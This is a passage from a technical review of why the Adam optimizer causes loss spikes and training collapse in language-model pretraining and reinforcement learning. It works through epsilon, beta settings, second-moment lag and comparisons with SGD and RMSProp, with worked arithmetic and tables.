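Now suppose a batch raises the gradient from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-7}$. The step immediately jumps from 0.01 to 0.31 times the learning rate, and reaches 0.89 times if the larger gradient lasts for ten steps. A layer that had barely been changing now takes nearly full-sized steps, and all the later layers depend on its output. The model gets worse, which makes the next gradient even larger, and the cycle repeats.

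The distribution of update sizes within each layer supports this account. In healthy layers it was a bell curve around zero, as expected if the gradients' signs vary and partly cancel. In some layers of the larger models, the ratio without epsilon had two peaks, one on each side of zero. More layers developed this pattern as training went on, but no layers in the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models showed it. In the spikes that the team plotted, the early layers' gradients exploded one step before the loss did.

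However, the two peaks sometimes formed and disappeared without a loss spike, so they indicate vulnerability to spikes but don't predict when one will come. The four runs also can't separate the effects of model size and batch size, since the largest model had by far the largest batch.

The mathematical argument that correlated gradients make Adam diverge is weaker than the observations. It assumes that a random vector is almost at right angles to the vector of its signs. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the cosine between the two is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so a step based only on signs still points largely downhill. Such a step can do damage because it is long.

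### An out-of-date second moment

The second moment can also be too small when the gradients are well above epsilon. In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their runs lasted 20,000 steps, and the largest model had about a billion parameters. Loss spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. The spikes occurred despite a 5,000-step warmup, so the cause wasn't the oversized first updates that warmup prevents.

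Lowering $\beta_2$ from 0.999 removed the spikes, which suggested that Adam's second-moment estimate was lagging behind the current gradients. Lowering $\beta_2$ too far slowed learning.

To measure this, the team compared each squared gradient with its running average, over all the weights in one layer:

$$\text{RMS}_t=\sqrt{\text{mean}\left(\frac{g_t^2}{v_t}\right)}$$

The RMS value is about 1 when the second moment is up to date. If every gradient in a layer suddenly becomes ten times larger, the second moment rises by only 10% with $\beta_2=0.999$, and the RMS value rises to 9.5. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the second moment rises almost sixfold, and the RMS value rises to only 4.1.

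RMS values predicted loss spikes only in the patch embedding, the first layer of the image model, which turns small squares of the picture into vectors. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a spike in this layer's RMS value. The probability of a loss spike falling in such a window by chance was 1%. This count doesn't measure how many of the RMS spikes were followed by a loss spike.

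The proposed fix, StableAdamW, divides a layer's learning rate by its RMS value whenever that value is above 1. In the example of a tenfold increase, this cancels its effect on the step. StableAdamW and gradient clipping both removed the spikes in the billion-parameter model, but StableAdamW gave better accuracy. Its success, together with the effect of lowering $\beta_2$, is good evidence that the outdated average helped cause the spikes. But the models were not language models, and the runs were short.

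### A second moment that keeps shrinking

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, explain how the second moment falls so far behind. They start with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. A plain gradient step gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

If $\eta\lambda=0.5$, the distance to the minimum halves at each step. At $\eta\lambda=2$, the weight jumps to the opposite side of the minimum, equally far away. At $\eta\lambda=3$, each step doubles the distance. Training is therefore unstable once the curvature $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$.

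On a quadratic function with curvature $\lambda=1$, plain gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2, but Adam, with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, produced loss spikes at far lower rates. Because the curvature is the same everywhere, the earlier theory that regions of lower loss tend to be more sharply curved can't explain these spikes.

What changes is Adam's effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt v$. As the weight approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink, the second moment follows, and the effective rate rises. Momentum (the averaging in the first moment) makes Adam more tolerant and raises the limit from 2 to

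$$2\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}=2\cdot\frac{1.9}{0.1}=38$$

In the experiments, the loss began to spike when the effective rate reached about 38, whatever the learning rate setting.

A real model has a different curvature in every direction. The Hessian matrix $H$ contains all of them, and Adam rescales it weight by weight. Leaving out bias correction, the preconditioned Hessian is

$$\hat H=\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\text{diag}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}\right)H$$

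Training becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of $\hat H$, which is the rescaled curvature in the sharpest direction, exceeds $2/\eta$.

#### Why the correction comes too late

Instability past this threshold should correct itself. When the weights overshoot, the gradients grow, which raises Adam's second-moment estimate and shortens the steps again. With a high $\beta_2$, the estimate rises too slowly to shorten the steps in time.

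The delay builds up while training is still stable. The second moment $v$ keeps at least a fraction $\beta_2$ of its value at each step, so at $\beta_2=0.999$ its square root falls by at most 0.05% per step. Suppose a weight's gradients shrink by 1% per step for 500 steps. $\sqrt v$ is then about 120 times larger than the current gradient, compared with only 1.3 times larger at $\beta_2=0.95$. If the steps then become unstable and the gradients grow by 20% per step, they need 27 steps to overtake $\sqrt v$ in the first case and two in the second. Until then, the second moment keeps shrinking, which makes the instability worse.

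In the one-weight experiment, the spike began at step 782, when the curvature passed the threshold, but the second moment $v$ kept shrinking until step 845. At the measured rate of 0.5% per step, $\sqrt v$ shrinks by 27% over those 63 steps, which raises the effective learning rate by 37%. With $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, the second moment tracked the gradients, and the loss oscillated without a large spike.

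#### Five stages and a predictor

Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages, which a small two-layer network illustrates:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers, the second moment decays, and the preconditioned curvature rises.
3. The curvature passes $2/\eta$ at step 179, and the loss spikes at step 184.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise the second moment, which lowers the preconditioned curvature.
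5. The curvature falls below the threshold, and the loss is decreasing again by step 206.

The five-step delay in the third stage occurs because a sharp direction does no harm until the gradient points along it. The team's predictor therefore measures the curvature in the direction of the gradient:

$$\lambda_{\text{grad}}=\frac{g^\top\hat H g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}>\frac2\eta$$

In another small network, the largest curvature exceeded the threshold at ten time steps, but only seven spikes occurred. All seven came when $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ also exceeded the threshold.

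With random batches, $\lambda_{\text{grad}}$ fluctuates too much to be reliable. Taking the smallest of three consecutive values ensures that only a sustained excess counts. In a Transformer with 10 million parameters, this matched all seven loss spikes. Because one of the three values comes from the following step, this method detects a spike as it starts and gives little advance warning.

The largest test used a 187-million-parameter language model and 100 billion tokens. Reducing $\beta_2$ consistently reduced the number of spikes, and a spike the team examined closely showed the expected pattern. The formal proof covers only a single weight trained on a quadratic loss without momentum.

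A second theorem shows that some learning rate schedules can't prevent the instability. In the one-weight problem, a rate that falls as a power of the step number, $\eta_0(t+1)^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, must eventually violate the stability condition if $\beta_2$ is close enough to 1. The theorem applies to a problem without noise, where the gradients can shrink towards zero. In reinforcement learning, batch noise normally keeps the second moment from shrinking that far, so the theorem doesn't contradict the benefit of decay in *Beyond Precision*.

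Bai and colleagues raised epsilon to 0.1 at the start of a spike and the spike disappeared, while Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it. Both can be right, because the right change depends on the size of the gradients in the run. When gradients are well above epsilon, raising it far enough shortens the steps. Lowering it helps when gradients are below epsilon, because the weights keep moving and never enter the frozen state that precedes the explosion.

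### Training at the edge of stability

Adam often stays close to the threshold for long periods without a spike, a state researchers call the edge of stability. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) attributes this to feedback. Above the threshold, the gradients grow, which raises the second moment and shortens the steps. Below it, the gradients shrink and the steps lengthen again.

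They track the preconditioned curvature along the gradient after Adam's rescaling, which they call the active curvature, in units where the threshold is 2. It stayed near 2 in several kinds of network, including GPT-2 medium, even when the curvature in the sharpest direction was far above the threshold. For Adam without momentum, they show that a step raises the loss exactly when a closely related average of the curvature over the step exceeds 2.

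Near the threshold, consecutive gradients point in almost opposite directions. The weights jump back and forth across a valley of the loss while their average position moves slowly along it, so the loss keeps falling. High curvature or a reversing gradient is therefore no reason to stop a run. Bai and colleagues attribute the damage to staying above the threshold for too long.

*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam is less prone to instability partly because momentum raises the stability threshold, by a factor of 19 at $\beta_1=0.9$. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) extends the analysis to losses that rise more steeply than a quadratic, and finds that the memory lengths of the two moments set the boundaries between stable and unstable behaviour.

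Fong and Yang's theory assumes gradients computed on the whole training set, and they leave open its extension to random batches. This is a serious limitation for reinforcement learning, where every batch is a small, noisy sample.

### The largest possible step

Kingma and Ba's limit of 3.2 learning rates applies to a single large gradient after a long series of zeros. Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *SoftSignSGD(S3)*, give the limit for any sequence of gradients. Once training is well under way, it is

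$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt v}\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2}}$$

provided that $\beta_1^2<\beta_2$. With the default values, the first factor is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}=3.16$. In the second, $\beta_1^2/\beta_2=0.81/0.999=0.811$, which gives $1/\sqrt{0.189}=2.30$. Their product is 7.27 learning rates. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the factors are 0.447 and 2.60, and the limit is only 1.16.

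The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A weight reaches it when its gradients all have the same sign and grow by a factor of $\beta_2/\beta_1$ per step, which is 11% for the default values. The first moment, with its short memory, then consists mostly of recent large gradients, while the second still includes many old small ones. The table compares this worst case with other patterns, for $\beta_1=0.9$:

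| Gradients of one weight | Step at $\beta_2=0.999$ | Step at $\beta_2=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise, typical step | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One huge gradient after zeros | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| Lasting jump to a huge value, at the peak | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| Steady growth at the worst rate | 7.3 | 1.2 |

Adam's step reaches its maximum of 7.3 times the learning rate only if the gradient grows a lot. Suppose a weight has had noisy gradients of size 1 for a long time, and then its gradients keep the same sign and grow by 11% per step. After 22 steps, the gradient is ten times larger and Adam's step is 4.3 times the learning rate. After 37 steps, the gradient is nearly fifty times larger and the step is 7.0 times the learning rate.

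Peng and colleagues argue that in a model with billions of weights, at least one is likely to take such an extreme step, which could start a chain reaction. A chain reaction from one weight seems doubtful at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a step of 7.3 learning rates moves a weight by only 0.0000073, so serious damage would probably require many weights to move at once. Peng and colleagues' own optimizer uses the same memory length for both averages, which limits every step to one learning rate. Training with it rarely produced loss spikes, even at ten times the usual learning rate, but it also differs from Adam in other ways that may have helped.

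This limit does not prevent spikes on its own. The 546-billion-parameter model had prominent spikes even though its settings, (0.9, 0.95), kept every weight from moving much more than 1.16 times the learning rate in a step once training was under way. When the weights in whole layers go from barely moving to each moving by nearly the learning rate, the combined update can be harmful even if no single weight moves unusually far.

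The worst case, where Adam's steps are largest, requires gradients that keep the same sign. In the edge-of-stability instability that Bai and colleagues describe, gradients tend to alternate in sign, so they partly cancel in the first moment. Lowering $\beta_2$ helps with this instability by making the second moment react sooner, and it helps with the worst case by lowering the maximum step.

### Why a spike may not heal in reinforcement learning

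In pretraining, the next batch doesn't depend on the model, so it still contains ordinary text even if a bad update damages the model. The model predicts that text badly, the loss rises, and the gradient points back towards better predictions. In the 546-billion-parameter run, the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps. It did not recover from some others, and the team had to restart the run and skip batches.

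In reinforcement learning, the damaged model writes the next batch itself. If it rarely finds a correct answer, most groups contain only wrong responses, and their advantages are all zero. The following numbers assume 64 prompts with eight responses each, a pass-or-fail reward and the same success rate on every prompt:

| Success rate | Average number of groups with both correct and wrong responses |
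|---|---|
| 50% | 63.5 |
| 5% | 21.5 |
| 1% | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of the batches contain nothing to learn from. In a real run some prompts are easier than others, so the signal would fade less evenly. Still, damage in reinforcement learning can remove the gradient that would correct it, whereas damage in pretraining makes that gradient larger.

Adam can slow the recovery further. Suppose that one unclipped gradient is 100 times the usual size and later gradients are normal again. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the enlarged second moment reduces later steps to about 30% of their usual size once the spike has faded from the first moment. After 1,000 steps, they are still only 46% of their usual size. These shorter steps help training become stable again in pretraining, but after a collapse in reinforcement learning they would also delay the return to the earlier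 reward.

#### What experiments have tested

The run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that stalled after one oversized update fits this explanation, but there was no matching run without that update to compare it with. A decline can also reverse, at least for a while. The Qwen3-1.7B run partly recovered before its final collapse.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning needs Adam. They point out that the data and the loss surface change as the policy changes, so Adam's stored averages may no longer suit the current gradient. They also suggest that the second moment matters less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. They found that plain gradient descent usually performs as well as Adam, which supports this suggestion but doesn't show that an outdated second moment causes collapses.

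The experiments by Molybog, Wortsman, Bai and their colleagues did not involve reinforcement learning, so applying their explanations to it is an inference. Some parts of those explanations carry over better than others.

The MiniMax team's measurements suggest that gradients below epsilon are, if anything, more likely in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Molybog and colleagues' account also involves gradients that barely change from step to step. That part fits reinforcement learning less well, because Mukherjee and colleagues found the first moment and the next gradient almost unrelated. A few early layers could still have steady gradients, since layers with tiny gradients hardly affect a figure for the whole model. The same measurement shows no sign of the regular reversals that Fong and Yang found, which would make the first moment and the next gradient point in nearly opposite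 directions, though noise may hide such reversals.

The pretraining finding that applies most easily to reinforcement learning is that Adam's second-moment estimate can be outdated after gradients change suddenly. In reinforcement learning, gradients can grow abruptly when more groups have mixed results, when responses become much longer or when a few importance ratios become very large. Logging Wortsman and colleagues' RMS value for each layer would show whether the second moment had fallen behind before a collapse, and it requires only numbers that Adam already has.

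The slow decay that Bai and colleagues describe has less time to develop in a run that fails at step 300. If a weight has gradients of constant size for 100 steps and gradients near zero after that, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ at step 300 is still 55% of its earlier value with $\beta_2=0.999$. Short runs can still spike, though, as the small network in their experiments did at step 184 with the same $\beta_2$.

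One could test recovery directly by applying one oversized update to a healthy run and then continuing training on two copies of the model. One copy would train on its own responses, and the other on responses from the undamaged model, with importance ratios to correct for the difference. If only the second copy recovered, that would be strong evidence that the damaged model's own responses were keeping it from recovering.

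## Setting epsilon and the moment averages

Besides the learning rate, Adam's epsilon, beta1 and beta2 affect stability. The two betas set how much weight past gradients get in Adam's moment averages. Most projects leave all three settings at their defaults, but *MiniMax-M1* reports that the defaults in the VeRL library, $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, could keep training from converging.

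The gradients in that project ranged from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, and most were below $10^{-14}$. Gradients from consecutive steps were only weakly correlated. The team kept $\beta_1$ at 0.9 but lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.95 and epsilon to $10^{-15}$.

### Frozen weights and wandering weights

For a steady positive gradient $g$, Adam's step is $g/(g+\epsilon)$ times the learning rate. The table gives this fraction:

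| Steady gradient | Epsilon 10⁻⁵ | Epsilon 10⁻⁸ | Epsilon 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.91 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At the default epsilon, a gradient of $10^{-14}$ moves the weight by a millionth of the learning rate. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, that step is $10^{-12}$. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, are about $2\times10^{-9}$ apart, so rounding removes the step and the weight never changes. At an epsilon of $10^{-15}$, the same gradient moves the weight by 0.91 times the learning rate.

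A tiny epsilon also amplifies noise. If gradients of size $10^{-14}$ are pure noise, Adam with an epsilon of $10^{-15}$ still moves the weight by about 0.21 times the learning rate per step, almost as far as if the noise were much larger. Over 1,000 steps these movements partly cancel, so the weight ends up about 29 times the learning rate from where it started, compared with 909 times for a steady gradient of the same size.

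An epsilon that is too large therefore mainly causes a stall, in which the reward barely rises because few weights move. An epsilon that is too small could contribute to a collapse, because many weights change without improving the reward. The distinction isn't perfect, since the pretraining research describes frozen layers that suddenly start moving and set off a spike. *MiniMax-M1* calls its failure non-convergence and shows no reward curve, so it could have been a collapse, though a stall fits the arithmetic better.

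### Two changes at once

*MiniMax-M1* describes no run that changes only epsilon or only $\beta_2$, so it can't show which change helped. The two settings also interact. Suppose a weight has had steady gradients of $10^{-14}$ and a gradient of $10^{-10}$ then arrives:

| Epsilon | Beta2 | Ordinary step, in learning rates | Step when the large gradient arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
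| 10⁻⁸ | 0.95 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.999 | 0.91 | 3.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

With the default epsilon, $\beta_2$ makes no difference to this weight, because epsilon is much larger than the square root of the second moment. Lowering epsilon alone lets the weight learn, but the weight then takes a step of 3.2 times the learning rate when its gradient jumps. Lowering $\beta_2$ as well reduces that step to 0.45 times the learning rate, which is a good reason to make both changes together, whether or not MiniMax-M1 needed both.

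The middle two rows are the missing experiments. If epsilon was the problem, a run with $\beta_2=0.999$ and an epsilon of $10^{-15}$ should at least start learning. If the slow second moment was the problem, a run with $\beta_2=0.95$ and the default epsilon should succeed.

The team also found that rounding errors in the output layer made the sampling and training programs compute different probabilities, which kept the reward from growing. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from just above 0.9 to above 0.99. If the team tried the default optimizer settings before fixing this, the mismatch may have contributed to the failure.

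There is also a problem with blaming the frozen weights. A gradient measures how much the objective changes per unit of movement in a weight. Suppose that all 456 billion weights of MiniMax-M1 had gradients of $10^{-14}$ and that each moved by $10^{-6}$ in the right direction. The objective would rise by only

$$4.56\times10^{11}\times10^{-14}\times10^{-6}\approx5\times10^{-9}$$

per step, or about 0.000005 over 1,000 steps. Unfreezing these weights could hardly have rescued the run by itself, unless the code had divided the loss by a very large constant before the team measured the gradients. Weights with gradients between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-8}$ could matter much more, and the default epsilon slows those down too.

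### Why another project measured much larger gradients

Mukherjee and colleagues calculated Adam's effective learning rate, $\eta/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, for each weight at step 50 of a GRPO run on programming tasks. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the effective rates ranged from about 0.1 to 100, and most were between 1 and 10. For most weights, $\sqrt v+\epsilon$ was therefore between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, at least ten million times larger than a typical gradient in MiniMax-M1.

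The upper end of 100 is $10^{-6}/10^{-8}$, the highest effective rate that the default epsilon allows. A minority of the weights were at that end. Their second moments are so small that epsilon masks their size, so some of these weights could have gradients as tiny as MiniMax-M1's.

Several differences between the projects make MiniMax-M1's gradients smaller:

- **Averaging over tokens.** MiniMax's loss averages over all the tokens in a group, and a larger average cancels more noise. Its responses could be 40,000 tokens long, compared with about 3,000 in the main experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, which could shrink noisy gradients about fourfold.
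- **Model size.** If two models have the same overall gradient norm, the larger one has smaller individual gradients. Going from 1.7 billion to 456 billion weights shrinks them by a factor of about 16.
- **Experts.** MiniMax-M1 uses only about a tenth of its weights for each token, so a weight in an expert gets gradients from fewer tokens. This could account for another factor of up to 10.

Together these factors come to about 600, which leaves a factor of more than 10,000 unexplained. Number formats can't easily explain the rest, because they affect whether a tiny gradient is rounded to zero but don't shrink a normal one. BF16 can represent $10^{-18}$, while FP16 can't represent nonzero magnitudes below about $6\times10^{-8}$.

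Part of the gap may come from comparing different quantities. *MiniMax-M1* reports the sizes of gradients, while the effective rates depend on a running average of their squares, which the largest gradients dominate. Suppose a weight has a gradient of $10^{-14}$ at most steps and $10^{-7}$ once in a thousand. A histogram of its gradients would show mostly $10^{-14}$, but $\sqrt v$ would average roughly $3\times10^{-9}$. Such weights are plausible in a model whose experts are active only for some tokens. The gap could also come from a constant factor in the loss, but neither paper describes its loss in enough detail to check.

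Multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect on Adam as dividing epsilon by that constant, if any gradient-clipping limit is also multiplied by it. An epsilon copied from another project is therefore meaningful only if both projects scale the loss in the same way.

The logged gradient norm gives a rough check. Dividing it by the square root of the number of weights gives the root-mean-square gradient. A norm of 0.1 in a 7-billion-parameter model gives

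$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{7\times10^9}}\approx1.2\times10^{-6}$$

which is more than a hundred times the default epsilon. The check can miss frozen layers, because a small number of large gradients can produce most of the norm.

### Reinforcement learning without Adam's averages

One way to avoid any problems Adam's moments cause is to remove them. Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW with three simpler optimizers. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses neither moment, SGD with momentum uses only a running sum of gradients, and RMSProp uses only the second moment.

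#### The case for dropping them

They first compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B. After 50 steps, the standard deviation of $\sqrt v$ across weights was $2.29\times10^{-7}$ in reinforcement learning and $5.11\times10^{-6}$, or 22 times as large, in supervised fine-tuning. They argue that giving each weight its own step size has little benefit if $\sqrt v$ is similar for all weights.

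However, the relative spread of $\sqrt v$ matters here, not its standard deviation. If every gradient became 22 times larger, the standard deviation would too, but the ratios between different weights' $\sqrt v$ values would stay the same. The reported effective learning rates span a factor of 1,000 in reinforcement learning, so Adam was still scaling updates very differently for some weights than for others.

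Their evidence against momentum is the alignment of −0.007 between the first moment and the next gradient in reinforcement learning. They attribute it to the changing policy, but noise alone could produce almost the same figure. If each weight's true gradient never changed but was only 3% as large as the noise, the expected alignment would be about 0.004, even though averaging gradients would be the right way to find the signal. The measurement also covers only one step in each kind of training.

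#### Final accuracy

The direct comparison is more persuasive. The models trained with GRPO on math problems, with four responses per prompt and a limit of 3,072 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, first with responses limited to about 3,000 tokens and then to about 8,000:

| Model | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 / 69.5 | 55.8 / 70.0 | 47.1 / 67.3 | 57.5 / 71.1 |
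| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.0 / 58.2 | 48.6 / 56.8 | 48.9 / 57.7 | 46.8 / 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.2 / 27.6 | 29.4 / 29.6 | 27.4 / 27.9 | 29.5 / 28.4 |

RMSProp scored higher than AdamW in all six comparisons, and SGD did so in five, but most of the differences are small. The comparison slightly favours the simpler optimizers, because the team tried two learning rates for RMSProp, three for SGD with momentum and five for SGD, but only $10^{-6}$ for AdamW. Some benchmarks are also very small. AIME has 30 problems per year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

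The one large drop, for SGD with momentum on Qwen3-8B, mostly disappears with the longer answer limit, which raises its AIME 2024 score from 23.3 to 60.0. This suggests that the shorter limit was cutting off the model's answers, not that the model had lost the ability to solve the problems.

SGD also changed far fewer weights than AdamW. In Qwen3-8B, only 0.01% of the weights had changed measurably after training with SGD, compared with about 9% with AdamW. Random movement could account for much of AdamW's figure. After 270 steps, a weight with pure-noise gradients ends up about 16 learning rates, or $1.6\times10^{-5}$, from its starting value. Numbers near 0.02 are about $1.2\times10^{-4}$ apart in BF16, so roughly one in ten such weights would round to a different value. This rough estimate fits the finding that reinforcement learning can reach the same accuracy without moving most of the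 weights that AdamW changes. It is also a reason not to make epsilon smaller than necessary.

#### What it says about collapse

The comparisons in the table can't show whether simpler optimizers prevent collapse, because Mukherjee and colleagues report no AdamW run that collapsed. Their main runs lasted 270 steps, fewer than *Beyond Precision*'s model took to fail. They also ran a longer comparison of 500 steps on programming-style puzzles that become harder as the model improves. SGD finished 0.6 to 1.5 points below AdamW, and training did not collapse with either optimizer.

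In the learning-rate sweep for SGD on Qwen3-8B, rates of 0.1 and 1 worked, and training was too slow at 0.01. The run at 10 crashed, which was the closest result to a collapse. SGD can therefore also fail when its steps are too large, and without gradient clipping, a spike can move a weight by any amount.

Adam tolerated effective learning rates of up to 100 in the same project because it gives its highest rates to weights with small gradients. SGD at a rate of 10 applies that rate to every weight, including those with the largest gradients.

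These results suggest a use for a larger epsilon. For weights whose gradients are well below epsilon, Adam behaves like SGD with an averaged gradient and a learning rate of $\eta/\epsilon$. With $\eta=10^{-6}$ and $\epsilon=10^{-5}$, that rate is 0.1, which Mukherjee and colleagues chose for most of their SGD runs. Adam would still bound the steps for weights with large gradients. Mukherjee and colleagues did not try these Adam settings, which might work well with gradients like theirs but would slow learning badly where steps need to be close to the full learning rate.

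### Momentum carries the policy past the clipping limit

When ratio clipping removes a token from the gradient, Adam's first moment still contains that token's earlier gradients. Fontana and colleagues prove that Adam can therefore keep moving the policy past the clipping limit after the gradient drops to zero.

Their preprint also calculates how quickly the push fades. With a zero gradient, each step multiplies the first moment by $\beta_1$ and the square root of the second by $\sqrt{\beta_2}$. Late in training, and with a negligible epsilon, the $k$-th step after clipping is

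$$\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^k$$

times as large as the last step before it. With MiniMax-M1's betas, Fontana and colleagues get 92% for the first step and 66% for the fifth. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the figures are 90% and 59%. A lower $\beta_2$ makes the overshoot slightly worse because the denominator shrinks faster.

Suppose a run makes eight updates on each batch, and each of the first four raises a good token's log-probability by 0.05. The ratio is then $e^{0.20}=1.22$, just above a clipping limit of 1.2, so clipping removes the token's gradient. If the other four updates contained only leftover momentum, they would raise the log-probability by another 0.16 with MiniMax-M1's betas, and the ratio would end at 1.44, about twice as far from 1 as the limit allows.

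This example is close to the worst case. In a real batch, clipping removes the gradients of only some tokens, and the gradients of the rest may push the weights the other way. The calculation also assumes that the earlier gradients pointed in similar directions. If consecutive gradients are nearly unrelated, as in MiniMax-M1, most of the leftover momentum is noise and doesn't push any particular token in a consistent direction. Gradients should be more similar across repeated updates on the same responses than across updates on new ones, so the effect matters most for runs that reuse a batch many times.

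In their preprint, Fontana and colleagues derive the overshoot but do not measure it in a training run or link it to a collapse. They also point out that GRPO works with a single update per batch, when clipping is inactive, and suggest that clipping may be unnecessary. That goes too far for runs with repeated updates. In the Qwen experiments by Zheng and colleagues, runs with two or more updates per batch collapsed early without ratio clipping. Clipping therefore helped in these runs, even though the optimizer's momentum could have weakened its effect.

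### Equal betas

Setting $\beta_1$ to zero removes the overshoot, but it also removes the averaging that softens a spike. Setting both betas to the same value gives the strictest limit on Adam's steps. The first two results below are in learning rates. The last column adds up seven steps after clipping, in multiples of the last step before it:

| Beta1, beta2 | Step after one huge gradient | Largest possible step | Movement in seven steps after clipping |
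|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.999 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.999 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.9, 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.95, 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 6.9 |

*The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why equal betas keep every step no larger than the learning rate. With equal betas, the first moment is a weighted average of past gradients, and the second is an average of their squares with the same weights. The square of an average can't exceed the average of the squares, so $m^2\le v$ and $|m|/\sqrt v\le1$. The paper also proves that this bound holds for every sequence of gradients only if the betas are equal.

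For example, suppose a weight's gradient is zero for a long time and then 10. With both betas at 0.9, the first moment is 1 and the second is 10, so the step is $1/\sqrt{10}=0.32$, a tenth of the step at the default $\beta_2$.

#### Policy collapse before language models

In earlier reinforcement learning work with smaller networks, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood (2023) studied agents whose performance falls after a period of learning, in *Overcoming Policy Collapse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to Zhou and colleagues, that paper and a later study of PPO linked such failures to Adam's moment settings and found that equal or similar betas could reduce some of them. The suspected cause is an out-of-date second moment, as in some pretraining spikes.

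*Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024) shows that equal betas do not reliably prevent collapse. Its PPO agent reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 time steps but became unstable after about 600,000. The authors suspected policy collapse and set both betas to 0.99. The agent then learned faster, passing 700 in under 100,000 time steps, but collapsed very quickly.

One racing experiment is weak evidence, but the table suggests a possible reason for its result. With both betas at 0.99, no step can exceed one learning rate, but the first moment averages over about 100 updates instead of 10. Much of that average may come from a policy the agent no longer follows. Lowering $\beta_2$ to match $\beta_1$ also makes the betas equal, but keeps momentum short.

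#### Equal betas in a language model

Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with ReMax, a policy-gradient method, and a reward model. With both betas set to 0.90, 0.92 or 0.95, ordinary Adam reached average rewards of 0.802, 0.798 and 0.801 over three random seeds. These scores come from steps 550 to 600, well after some other models had collapsed.

The exact value evidently made little difference in that range. But no run used unequal betas, so the experiments can't show that equal betas improved stability, and the paper doesn't claim that they are always better.

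They also tested a version of Adam that stores the ratio between the moments, rounded to one of 16 values. Its average reward was slightly higher than ordinary Adam's at all three settings, though the difference was sometimes within the variation between seeds. Like the results with SGD, this suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't need a very precise second moment.

### Choosing the settings

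For full fine-tuning, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$ are a sensible starting point. Compared with the default, they cut the largest possible step from 7.3 learning rates to 1.2, but they also cause a slightly larger overshoot and a noisier second moment. Setting both to 0.9 is also reasonable, but it reduces the largest step only a little further. Removing momentum is a reason to lower $\beta_2$ as well, because with $\beta_1=0$, one huge gradient produces a step of 32 learning rates at $\beta_2=0.999$ and 4.5 at $\beta_2=0.95$.

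Epsilon should depend on the model's gradients. After warmup, an engineer can plot the bias-corrected $\sqrt{\hat v}$ for each layer and compare it with epsilon. The correction matters early in a run. At step 50 with $\beta_2=0.999$, the square root of the uncorrected average that Adam stores is typically about 4.5 times too small, which makes epsilon look more important than it is.

If $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is at least ten times epsilon for nearly all weights, epsilon shortens their steps by at most 9%, and $10^{-8}$ is fine. If whole layers fall below that ratio, it is worth checking first whether the code divides the loss by an unnecessary constant. If it doesn't, epsilon can be lowered to about a tenth of the typical $\sqrt{\hat v}$ in the layers that need to learn. MiniMax-M1's epsilon of $10^{-15}$ is broadly consistent with this rule, since it is a tenth of $10^{-14}$.

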